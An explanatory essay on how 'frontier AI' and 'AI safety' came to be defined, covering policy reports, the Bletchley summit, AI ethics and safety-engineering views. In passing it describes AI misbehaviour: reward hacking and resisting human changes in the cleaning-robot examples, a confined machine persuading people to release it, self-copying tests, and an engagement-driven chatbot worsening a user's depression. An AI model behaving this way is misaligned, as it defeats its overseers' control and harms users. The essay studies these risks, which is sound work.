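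*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a November 2026 report from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, defines frontier AI by capability and sets no threshold for compute or model size. It also includes agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human help, as well as groups of agents and robots, provided that developers build them on frontier models. The boundary can shift with the tools and permissions people give a system. The same model presents different risks when it can only chat than when it has access to a hospital's computers, though its training compute is the same in both cases.

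This flexibility works better in a survey of risks than it would in a law, because a company could not tell from the definition whether the law covered it. It is also unclear how much a system's permissions affect whether it counts as frontier AI. An agent running on GPT-4 might control a power station, but the World Internet Conference's definition seems to exclude that agent because GPT-4 is no longer "at the frontier of capability".

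### Dangerous models behind the frontier

How dangerous a model is depends on what it can do, who has access to it and how they use it. If "frontier" is defined relative to the most advanced models of the time, whether a model qualifies depends on what other models can do. A new frontier model is often also among the most dangerous, because the leading model can usually do the most harm as well as the most good. As it ages, it can lose its frontier status to newer models without becoming any less dangerous.

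Suppose a model is just capable enough to guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. It is the best model in the world when it is released. Its developer keeps it on company servers, refuses suspicious requests and bans suspicious users. Two years later, 30 better models exist and a similar one is free to download. The free model has never been at the frontier, but it gives the same help to more people, with fewer obstacles.

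The delay may be much shorter than two years. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed ones by about four months. Its index rose 41 points in the 42 months between GPT-4 and Astra, or about a point a month. At that average pace, the best open model when Astra was released would have scored roughly four points lower than Astra, or about 163. A strict moving test would exclude that model, although it would have scored about 37 points above GPT-4, which was at the frontier during the Bletchley summit. Its developer could not withdraw it, because people would already have copies.

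*Frontier AI Regulation* lists earlier cases of AI capabilities spreading. Meta announced its language model LLaMa in February 2023 and let researchers apply for access. Within a week, users had posted it on several websites in breach of the terms. The following month, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 adapting LLaMa in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. Other cases were slower. An open equivalent of the protein model AlphaFold 2 took about two years. The paper uses these examples to show that capabilities spread, so they don't indicate the typical speed, but a dangerous capability would stay dangerous for much longer than two years.

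A model's rank can affect how dangerous it is where attackers and defenders compete. A model that finds flaws in software is most threatening when nobody else has a better one. Once defenders have used a stronger model to find and fix flaws in the same software, attackers using the old model have fewer left to exploit. So GPT-4 might be less of a threat to a well-maintained network in 2026 than it was in 2023. The argument is weaker for biology, because governments cannot patch the human body's vulnerabilities the way developers patch software. It also does not apply to organisations that never install updates.

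California's legislators wrote in the findings at the start of their law that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need further legislation. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends "frontier AI" for work on the most advanced models at a given time, but similarly warns that governance should not be limited to those models.

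A lower-performing system can therefore be a safety problem even for someone who cares only about catastrophes. To exclude it, they would have to show that it isn't capable enough to make catastrophic harm possible, or that defences can now prevent that harm, and its rank among other systems doesn't establish either.

### Should people stop saying "frontier AI"?

Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, an article in the journal AI and Ethics, argues that the phrase "frontier AI" does harm and that people should reject it. Critics also object to the frontier metaphor and to the term's origin in the AI industry.

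Sanders and Schneier (2024), in *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*, call the frontier a "scary metaphor". They argue that people in American history treated the idea of land up for grabs as permission for imperialism and exploitation, and that the same could happen with AI. Jacobin, which first published the essay, charged in its introduction that big technology companies had used the image to declare themselves accountable to no law. AI developers work in a world full of people with existing rights, so the image of empty land that belongs to whoever arrives first does not fit their situation.

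In a blog post from the month before the summit, Nerlich (2023) quotes Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI, who complained that OpenAI had coined the term. Stilgoe thought the government had let the industry set the agenda and that the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary".

The industry helped to establish the term. Eight of the 24 people named on *Frontier AI Regulation* listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or the research arm of the AI company Cohere. But most of the 24 came from universities, think tanks and other organisations, and the paper used the term to argue for more regulation. *Frontier AI Regulation* argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough and considered requiring licences for frontier models. California and New York have since used the word in laws that regulate AI companies. These uses are hard to reconcile with the claim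 that "frontier" means freedom from control, though the metaphor can still encourage recklessness in people who have not read the laws.

The best reply to the critics defends the category of frontier AI more than the word "frontier". New models may have capabilities that nobody, including their developers, has seen before, and these are likely to appear first in the most advanced systems. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that a model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more training, while particular abilities can improve suddenly. Their examples were harmless, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, and they noted that other researchers dispute whether the jumps are real. The argument holds even if a dangerous ability grows gradually, because the leading model will still usually be the first to have enough of it to cause harm, and testers will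 have had no earlier model to learn from.

This is a good reason to have a name for the newest models and to examine them especially carefully, though "the most advanced models" would work just as well as a name and wouldn't bring gold rushes to mind. It doesn't justify ignoring older models, because people discover new abilities in those too. Users found that existing language models solved problems much better when simply told to reason step by step. Years after GPT-3's release, another user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. A regulator who worries about unknown capabilities should test new models first, and test them again when somebody finds a better way to use them.

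## How did "AI safety" come to mean the risks of advanced AI?

The narrow meaning of "AI safety" goes back at least to 2012, when two researchers proposed a field of "AI Safety Engineering" for future machines at least as intelligent as people. In 2016 a group of machine-learning researchers used "AI safety" for accidents in more ordinary systems, and in 2021 two of them helped extend the term to extreme risks again. Meanwhile, researchers who studied bias and similar harms built a separate field, usually called AI ethics. So when the British government looked for AI safety experts in 2023, many of those it found worked on extreme risks.

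### Machines more capable than people

Concern about advanced AI is older than the term "AI safety". As Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that increasingly efficient machines might come to dominate people. Five years later, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than humans at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

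Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox took up Good's argument in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). Yampolskiy was a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Fox was a research associate of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. They limited their proposed field to AI of roughly human ability or above, which they called artificial general intelligence (AGI). They judged every existing system to be below that level, so the field excluded all AI available at the time.

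Yampolskiy and Fox argued that intelligence and good intentions are independent, so a machine could be extremely capable at pursuing almost any goal. Because most goals are easier to reach with more resources, a machine far more powerful than humans, with goals that left out human welfare, would compete with people for energy and materials, and win. They thought that rules would fail because a cleverer machine could find ways round them, and that punishment would not deter a machine stronger than the state. Giving the machine one good goal would not be enough either, because a machine that cared only about happiness might wire everyone's brain to an electrical supply.

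Yampolskiy and Fox concluded that engineers would have to build in the whole range of human values and ensure, preferably with a mathematical proof, that the machine kept them while it improved itself. Until then, developers could confine the machine and ask it only "safe questions". For example, a scientist with two possible cancer cures might ask which to test first. The wrong answer would waste three years, but the machine could not introduce a harmful cure of its own. They considered confinement a stopgap, since a superintelligent machine might persuade people to release it.

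The two men contrasted safety with ethics, by which they meant machine ethics, the attempt to give machines moral judgement. In an interview with MIRI, Yampolskiy described the goal of machine ethics as building an "artificial ethicist", whereas he wanted machines that were inherently safe. This early dispute was about how to design a future mind and had little to do with the concerns of today's AI ethics, such as bias and privacy.

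MIRI (2014) gave another reason to treat general systems separately. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play to win from any arrangement of pieces, but it could only play chess. An AGI would pursue its goals just as consistently in a very wide range of situations, which would make it exceptionally useful to science but also a distinctive safety problem.

Even Yampolskiy sometimes applied the term to existing systems. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) collects reported failures of existing AI. It counts these as safety failures, but only moderately serious ones, comparable to cybersecurity failures, and treats failures of general AI separately. By then the term could cover both existing and general AI, even for someone who thought general AI mattered far more.

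### Accidents with a cleaning robot

The same year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) tried to turn the subject into ordinary machine-learning research. Its six authors, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, complained that public discussion had focused on extreme scenarios involving superintelligence, which could lead to imprecise speculation. They described MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own and noted that it had paid little attention to modern machine learning.

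Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents, which happen when a designer has a task in mind but the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. They mentioned in passing that people often called reducing this risk "AI safety" in public discussions. They chose five problems that researchers could already study with experiments, and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

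| Problem | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The robot's objective ignores part of its surroundings | It knocks over a vase because that is quicker than going round |
| Reward hacking | The objective has a loophole | It switches off its own vision so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Asking a human every time costs too much | It must tell a lost phone from a sweet wrapper with few chances to ask |
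| Safe exploration | It learns by trying things, some of them dangerous | It puts a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | It uses harsh factory cleaning products in an office |

These problems are harder than they sound. If the designer tries to protect the vase by penalising the robot whenever the room changes, the robot has a reason to stop people from changing the room. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, so that the robot is penalised only for its own effects. But "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is holding a heavy box, because it would drop the box if it went limp.

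The paper doesn't fit the narrow meaning of AI safety, because most of its examples are minor and none requires a frontier system. One is a medical classifier that gives a wrong diagnosis so confidently that no human checks it. Amodei and colleagues expected these problems to matter more as systems became more autonomous, but they thought the work was worth doing whether or not superintelligence arrived.

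"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" doesn't fit the broad meaning either. Amodei and colleagues set aside privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and economic policy as related problems for other researchers. Using a frontier model to make a biological weapon would have counted as abuse, because the harm is deliberate. This is the one case that supporters of both scopes now agree is AI safety, yet it was outside the main subject of the field's best-known early paper.

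Where fairness fits is less clear. If a designer wants accurate benefits decisions and the system wrongly refuses claimants from one ethnic group, that is unintended harm, which is what Amodei and colleagues meant by an accident. But they listed discrimination separately, under the heading "Related Problems in Safety", which suggests that they may have considered it a safety problem that others were handling. They said they strongly supported such work, so the paper is poor evidence that they thought bias was unimportant or unrelated to safety.

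They also pointed to engineers who had mathematically verified the American system for avoiding mid-air collisions. Those engineers had been making automated systems safe for years, mostly without modern machine learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched three of the five problems to real-world cases, to look for difficulties that the technical definitions had missed.

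After 2016 the term could refer to a household robot as easily as to a superintelligence, and some researchers began to use more specific names. Everitt, Lea and Hutter, in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), used "AGI safety" for the dangers of future general systems. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, which cites their review, instead defined AI safety broadly, as concerned with "all possible dangers and harmful effects" of AI. This definition from within the safety field was as broad as the one the British government offered before the Bletchley summit.

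### The return of extreme risks

John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, also co-wrote its best-known successor, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). It defined its field as machine-learning research that aims to make the adoption of the technology more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Long-tail risks come from rare events. The paper divided the work into robustness (withstanding unusual events and attacks), monitoring (noticing dangers), alignment, and systemic safety, which includes using machine learning to defend against cyberattacks.

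This was only a partial return to the concerns of 2012. A long-tail event need not be a catastrophe. One of the paper's examples is a stop sign that a traffic officer holds upside down, which a driver should ignore. A self-driving car that gets this wrong might kill a few people or none. Another example is the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading systems reacted to one another and wiped about a trillion dollars off share values within minutes. Those systems were far less capable than today's frontier models.

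Hendrycks and colleagues brought deliberate misuse into the field. They wanted monitoring to catch people who used AI for cyberattacks, social manipulation or research on new weapons. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that they defined "safety" more broadly than Amodei and colleagues had, adding monitoring and systemic effects. But they also put more emphasis on the worst outcomes.

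They also concentrated on cases where greater capability could be expected to make systems less safe, which favours research on advanced AI. A crude scoring model that wrongly denies people benefits would probably improve with greater capability, so it would not be a priority. A model that helps people design weapons would be, because it becomes more dangerous as it gets better at chemistry. The paper uses this criterion to choose problems and does not claim that the scoring model is safe.

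Plenty of research continued in the older, more modest sense. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, sorts the risks that researchers addressed into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, meaning faulty or unusual data.

### AI ethics and its separate conferences

AI ethics took shape in the same years around harms researchers could measure in products already on sale. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. They assembled 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and compared error rates by gender and skin type. None of the programs misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but one misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, a difference that a single accuracy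 figure for each program would have hidden.

Buolamwini and Gebru presented the study in New York at the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, which grew out of workshops that began in 2014. Another conference, on AI, ethics and society, also started in 2018. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) reported that AI safety still had no independent conference, although the large machine-learning conferences regularly held workshops on it. The paper also mentions that AI industry leaders and philanthropic organisations concerned with existential risk supported the field.

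The face programs could have been an example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The companies presumably did not intend them to fail so often on darker-skinned women, and their poor performance on people who were scarce in the training data is close to distributional shift. The division between the two fields depended at least as much on who did the work and what they worried about as on any principle about what counts as safety.

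By 2023 journalists often described AI safety and AI ethics as the sides of a "schism". Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to this description in *Talking about a ‘schism’ is ahistorical* (2023). The post contrasts people who fear all-powerful AI going rogue with people who address harms that automation is already causing, and it rejects the idea that these are two halves of one debate. A schism divides a group that was once united, as when the Eastern and Western churches separated, and AI safety and AI ethics had no such common past.

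The earlier texts mostly support her on the history. Yampolskiy and Fox came to safety through arguments about superintelligence, Buolamwini and Gebru came to bias by testing commercial products, and Amodei and colleagues already treated fairness as a neighbouring subject in 2016. The two fields had some contact, but not enough to make them a single community that later broke up. Amodei and colleagues hoped for a "fruitful intersection" with research on fairness, and the philosopher Émile Torres worked on AI safety before turning to AI ethics.

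Bender's point that AI ethics and AI safety have separate origins weakens the claims that AI ethics was pushed out of an originally broad field of AI safety or that it is a late distraction from that field. But the separate origins are little help in deciding what the term should cover now, because two fields can develop separately and still turn out to study the same kind of harm.

### Forums, forecasts and money

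Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, examined how people concerned with extreme risks formed and sustained a community. They traced its ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good; longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future; and the study of existential risk. They called it an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

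Ahmed and colleagues studied four parts of the community: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography, meaning research based on observing a group's practices. Ahmed and colleagues use an imaginary student to illustrate how the four parts fit together. She joins a university group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and follows online debates about how to do the most good. She then takes a job building language models at a technology company and, in her spare time, reads safety papers that members have posted on the same forums. By then, the community has shaped what she reads, where she works and which risks she considers serious.

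Money helped spread this meaning. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the grant-making body linked to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, supported many of the community's organisations and projects. Shazeda Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some of the fund's grants paid for computer science professors to spend a semester on research instead of teaching. She said some of the professors thought of it as just another grant and did not look into the ideas behind it. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue in which the study appeared, said in the same interview that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits spent $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress.

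The study is good evidence of how this community recruits people and spreads its ideas, but weaker evidence of why the narrow meaning reached governments. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out other communities, so they can't show whether AI ethics researchers with the same money and forums would have had the same influence. The FTX money cannot be the whole explanation, since the exchange went bankrupt in November 2022 and the community's influence grew sharply the following year. OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month as the bankruptcy, and that probably did more to make politicians listen than any grant.

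A community organised in this way can also become cut off from criticism. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* points out the community's reliance on trust and reputation, and warns that everyone could end up thinking alike. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly says that researchers worried about existential risk escaped some of academia's problems by building their own institutions, but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

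### From open letters to a government taskforce

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and use the time to develop shared safety protocols for advanced AI. The letter focused on advanced systems but covered a fairly broad range of possible harms, including propaganda, job losses and the loss of control over civilisation.

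Gebru, Bender and two co-authors replied on 31 March. In 2021 they had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of large language models. They argued that the letter dwelt on imagined future AI and neglected what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking data without permission. They wanted regulation to force companies to be open about their systems.

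At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit led by Dan Hendrycks, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Many readers probably connected the statement with the word "safety" because it is in the organisation's name, although the statement itself does not use the word.

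British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had already announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million of funding in April, so the May statement could not have prompted it. The taskforce was originally named after a technology, and its purpose was partly commercial. In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, which announced the choice of chair, the UK government promised "vital AI safety research" along with efforts to seize the opportunities of foundation models.

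On 7 September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. In its first progress report, the taskforce explained the change by citing the risks of more capable systems (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). It said a model better at writing software might increase cyber threats, and one better at biology might increase biological threats. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the new name acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI.

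The government depended heavily on outside experts. When Hogarth arrived in June, the responsible department had one researcher who specialised in frontier AI. Eleven weeks later his team included people from DeepMind, Microsoft and several safety non-profits, among them Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, joined the advisory board. The Center became a partner, as did ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could copy themselves and adapt without human help.

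Security officials were equally prominent. The board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the deputy national security adviser. This combination probably helps explain why the summit concentrated on misuse and loss of control, since security officials deal with hostile people and alignment researchers study systems that don't behave as their developers intended. The board also had a practising family doctor. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that designs ways to govern new technology, was to help with "social evaluations" of models, but no organisation known mainly for research on bias was among the first partners.

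The government was still deciding what "frontier" meant. In September, the technology news site UKTN (2023) reported a definition that required capabilities that could "severely threaten public safety and global security". This was very close to the definition in *Frontier AI Regulation* two months earlier. By October, the government's science office, GO-Science (2023), was using the "match or exceed" definition that went into the Bletchley Declaration.

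## What do the broader meanings of AI safety include?

Many campaigners and some politicians use "AI safety" to mean preventing every kind of harm from AI. Sociotechnical researchers focus more on how to judge whether a system is safe, and want to study the people and institutions around it as well as the model. Safety engineers count only some kinds of harm, but they look for them in any system, whether it is a frontier model or a car.

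### Every harm from every system

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society, defined "AI safety" in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) with the coming summit in mind. It thought the term should mean keeping people and society safe from the harms that AI systems cause today, and should include redress and ways to contest decisions for people whom AI has already harmed. It sorted the harms into four types.

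| Type of harm | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | A system fails or acts in a way nobody anticipated | A self-driving car crashes, or a program discriminates when it sifts job applications |
| Misuse | Someone uses a system maliciously | Someone generates misinformation with ChatGPT |
| Structural | AI changes how society, politics or the economy works | Automation removes or alters many people's jobs |
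| Upstream | Developers cause harm while building a system | A company gives the workers who prepare its data poor conditions |

The Institute wanted the summit to discuss nearby risks as well as "larger but less knowable ones". It did not intend the word "today" to exclude future catastrophes, although a literal reading would.

Upstream harms are hard to count as safety problems if safety is a property of a system. People don't call a shirt unsafe because the factory underpaid its workers. Habli and McDermid (2024), in *AI Safety*, an article for safety engineers, point out that a model might be "safe enough" to use even if its development raised serious ethical and legal concerns. Upstream harms are easier to include when "AI safety" refers to a policy goal, since a government can aim to prevent all the damage an industry does, even from products that never reach a customer.

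Redress stretches the term too, because compensation comes after the harm. But the prospect of paying it can make a company more careful.

Two months later, the Institute's *Seizing the 'AI moment'* (Davies and Birtwistle, 2023) warned that a definition based mainly on extreme risks would "in practice place all existing AI systems out of scope". This is too strong as a general claim, because a definition limited to catastrophic harm can include an existing biological design tool, and one limited to frontier AI can include the best models already on sale.

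Their warning makes more sense as a response to the industry's definition of frontier models at the time. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, the companies defined frontier models as ones that "exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. No existing model can do that, so a rule for frontier models alone would have exempted everything the companies were selling. The British definition avoided this problem by including models that "match or exceed" those capabilities.

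Davies and Birtwistle's stronger argument is that risk depends on where people use a system as well as on how capable it is. A system far behind the frontier can cause unexpected harm when an organisation puts it to a new use without testing it for that use. Their comparison with other industries is less convincing. They wrote that "safety" in fields such as food protects the values people care about, and gave keeping food affordable as an example. But food inspectors look for contamination, and people don't call food unsafe because it is expensive.

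The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023), an October briefing published before the summit, described the agenda as still mainly about technical ways to avoid hypothetical extreme risks, though it had "broadened somewhat" in the preceding weeks. The Institute was still raising the issue in August 2025, when it proposed tests for a British AI bill. One test was who decides what "safe AI" means, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025).

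The American government made a similar case in public. On 1 November 2023, as the summit opened at Bletchley, Vice-President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the US embassy in London. A White House background note, reproduced by the American Presidency Project (2023), lists "Defining AI Safety" among its goals. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) began with cyberattacks and biological weapons, which she said are often called existential threats. She then asked whether it is not also existential for an old man when a faulty algorithm throws him off his healthcare plan, or for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs. Her other examples were a father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, and a public that can no longer tell fact from fiction. She concluded that to define AI safety,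 governments must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to humanity as well as to individuals, communities and institutions.

Harris was playing on the word "existential", since losing health cover can ruin a man's life without threatening humanity. Her definition doesn't depend on the wordplay, because it requires only that harm to one person can be a safety issue, as people already accept with faulty brakes. None of her four examples was an upstream harm, so her definition may have been a little narrower than the Institute's.

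Two days before the speech, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to the British prime minister. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists Amnesty International, Mozilla and the American trade union federation AFL-CIO among the signatories. They complained that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities AI affects most and dwelt on remote existential risks. They were concerned about harms such as losing a job because of an algorithm, unfair profiling for a loan based on a postcode, and authoritarian surveillance. "To make AI truly safe", they wrote, "we must tackle these" and many other issues. They argued that doing so would also lay the foundations for managing future risks.

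Most of the letter was about who took part in the summit and what they would discuss, and only that sentence bears directly on what "safe" means. Surveillance is the hardest of its examples to classify. A facial recognition system that accurately identifies protesters does what the police who bought it want, so the harm is not an accident, and the police would deny that it is misuse. The system looks unsafe only from the protesters' point of view. Davies and Birtwistle had anticipated this difficulty when they asked, "safety for whom, and from what?"

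### Testing more than the model

A different broad meaning of AI safety came from within the industry rather than from its critics. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and 11 colleagues at Google DeepMind objected to judging safety only by testing a system's technical parts, such as its training data and outputs. They proposed evaluating generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, in three layers.

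Evaluators can study misinformation at three layers. At the capability layer, they measure how often a system produces false statements. At the human interaction layer, they study whether people believe those statements, which depends on who is using the system, for what purpose, and whether the product clearly labels AI-generated content. At the systemic impact layer, they look for effects on society, such as declining trust in the news. Those effects depend partly on whether people have other sources of reliable information, such as fact-checkers.

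An AI system can have good results at one layer and bad results at another. Suppose a chatbot gives ten million answers a day and only 1% are wrong. That is still 100,000 false answers a day, and if most users trust it completely, it may mislead far more people than a less accurate chatbot whose few users check everything. Some harms are also too small to detect in any one conversation but become visible across a population.

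Evaluators can work on all the layers at once, because the layers don't form a sequence. The layers also affect one another. For example, developers often pay people to rate a model's answers and then train the model on those ratings. The raters' opinions, which come from the society around them, therefore shape what the model can do.

Weidinger and colleagues then collected all the relevant evaluations they knew of up to 10 October 2023. Google DeepMind (2023) reported that 85.6% of them tested capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. Even popular topics had large gaps. The researchers found 83 evaluations of how systems represent different groups of people, but these mostly tested text and rarely covered traits such as age, religion or disability. They found none for video. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, which reviews more than 200 evaluations, also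 reports few for anything other than text. These counts are a rough guide to where effort went in 2023, since a quick automated test and a long field study each count as one evaluation.

The sociotechnical meaning of AI safety contrasts with a purely technical one. *The increasing impact of AI*, by Read, quotes a technical definition from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, which describes AI safety as an area of machine-learning research that looks for the causes of unintended behaviour and develops tools to make systems work safely and reliably. This definition includes work that makes a model slightly more accurate but excludes teaching people to check the model's answers, even if the teaching prevents more harm.

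Weidinger and colleagues also included a wide range of harms, from hateful content and leaked private information to malicious use and environmental damage. But their method doesn't require such a long list. For instance, trials that measure how much AI helps people with harmless stand-ins for weapons work are tests of human interaction. Someone could therefore accept the sociotechnical approach and still limit AI safety to catastrophes.

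### What safety engineers mean by "safe"

The sociotechnical approach borrows from safety engineering, which moved from checking components one at a time to studying whole systems, including the people who operate them. Fearnley and Habli take their definition of safety from this field, as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. The same definition underlies international standards for electronic systems and road vehicles.

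The word "unacceptable" means a safe system can still hurt people. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and engineers can rarely reduce it to zero. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is a value judgement that differs between industries. An operation that kills one patient in a hundred may be acceptable if most patients would die without it, but nobody would accept a lift that killed one passenger in a hundred.

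Safety in this sense also depends on the context of use. An image classifier's mistake that does little damage in a photo album may kill someone if the classifier is guiding a car. Habli and McDermid describe how an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The system misclassified her and misjudged her path, and by the time it predicted a crash, it could no longer avoid one automatically. Investigators nevertheless found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed that Uber's safety culture had made operators more likely to trust the system too much.

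An engineer would call Herzberg's death a clear safety failure, but it falls outside the strictest form of the narrow scope because the car was not a frontier general-purpose system and the harm was not catastrophic.

Safety engineers disagree about how many of AI's other harms their field should cover. Habli and McDermid applied several possible limits to six hypothetical systems. All six would count if AI safety covered every harm, but the engineers' focus on physical, psychological and environmental harm includes them only to varying degrees.

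| Imagined system | When its harm would count as a safety issue |
|---|---|
| A self-driving car misreads stop signs and crashes | Always |
| A health screening tool works less well for patients with dark skin | If safety includes bias that ends in harm to health |
| A tool for doctors weakens trust in human clinical judgement | If safety includes other direct causes of such harm |
| A generative system spreads fake news that erodes trust in regulators | If safety includes indirect causes as well |
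| A sentencing system makes racially biased recommendations | Perhaps, as an indirect cause |
| AI-generated posts undermine confidence in an election | Perhaps, as an indirect cause |

Habli and McDermid thought that including indirect causes was the most promising approach. Engineers would still focus on the core harms, but they would have to consider unfairness and misinformation wherever these contributed to those harms. They feared that the all-harms meaning might overwhelm current safety methods.

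Almost any injustice eventually damages somebody's health, so under their compromise an engineer who traced the consequences far enough could count nearly everything as a safety problem. The compromise also makes health the reason for caring about the sentencing system, which is strange. An innocent man who spends ten extra years in prison has lost his liberty, which would be a grave harm even if he came out in perfect health.

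### Has the meaning of "safety" crept?

Fearnley and Habli compare the use of "safety" in AI with the engineers' baseline and call its spread "concept creep", a term the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. In the 1970s, for example, psychologists used "bullying" for aggression among children that was deliberate, repeated and aimed at someone less powerful. They later applied it to milder behaviour, such as a single act or an unintended one (vertical creep), and to different kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague or abusing someone online (horizontal creep).

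According to Fearnley and Habli, the meaning of AI safety has crept vertically from severe psychological injury to lowered wellbeing, such as the anxiety that a social media feed may cause by encouraging people to compare themselves with others. It has also crept horizontally to include systemic injustice, such as when hiring systems repeatedly disadvantage the same groups.

They also count existential risk as horizontal creep. By their baseline, even the narrow meaning of AI safety is an expansion, so its supporters can't simply accuse everyone else of stretching an established word.

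The argument works better for some existential risks than for others. Human extinction is the most extreme possible harm to human health rather than a new kind of harm. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency. Many researchers would call it an existential catastrophe if people lived long and comfortable lives under machines they could never overrule. Such a future need not damage anyone's health, property or environment, so this part of existential risk does go beyond the baseline.

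The narrow meaning also differs from traditional safety engineering, which has mostly dealt with accidents. It includes deliberate attacks but leaves out ordinary accidents like the Uber crash.

"Creep" is a slightly misleading description of the history because it suggests that people working on AI began with the engineers' definition and gradually moved away from it. Yampolskiy and Fox were already writing about superintelligent machines when they proposed "AI Safety Engineering" in 2012. Fearnley and Habli partly allow for this, since they say they are comparing safety in general with AI safety as well as tracing changes over time. Safety engineers were also broadening their own definition. Habli and McDermid describe how these engineers, who traditionally concentrated on death, injury and damaged property, paid growing attention to stress and trauma over the previous two decades and belatedly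 began to include environmental damage.

Fearnley and Habli think the creep can help by making developers state which harms they have considered, for instance in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. They also report complaints that the term has become overloaded, and they don't judge whether the creep has been good or bad overall.

### A companion chatbot and a depressed user

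In one hypothetical case, a man with mild depression talks to a companion chatbot for several hours every night. It expresses sympathy, agrees that nobody else understands him and always invites another message. Over six months he stops seeing his friends, and his depression becomes so severe that he needs hospital treatment. The developer designed the chatbot to keep users subscribed and did not mean to make him ill.

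The case is hypothetical, and the evidence that chatbots cause depression is weaker than Fearnley and Habli's summary suggests. They write that studies have shown overreliance on chatbots to be a risk factor for depression, but their citation leads to a Guardian article explaining what ChatGPT is, probably by mistake. For loneliness, they cite a qualitative analysis of emotional dependence on the chatbot Replika, which can help explain how dependence develops but not how common it is. People who are already depressed may also use chatbots more, so a correlation alone would not show that chatbots cause depression.

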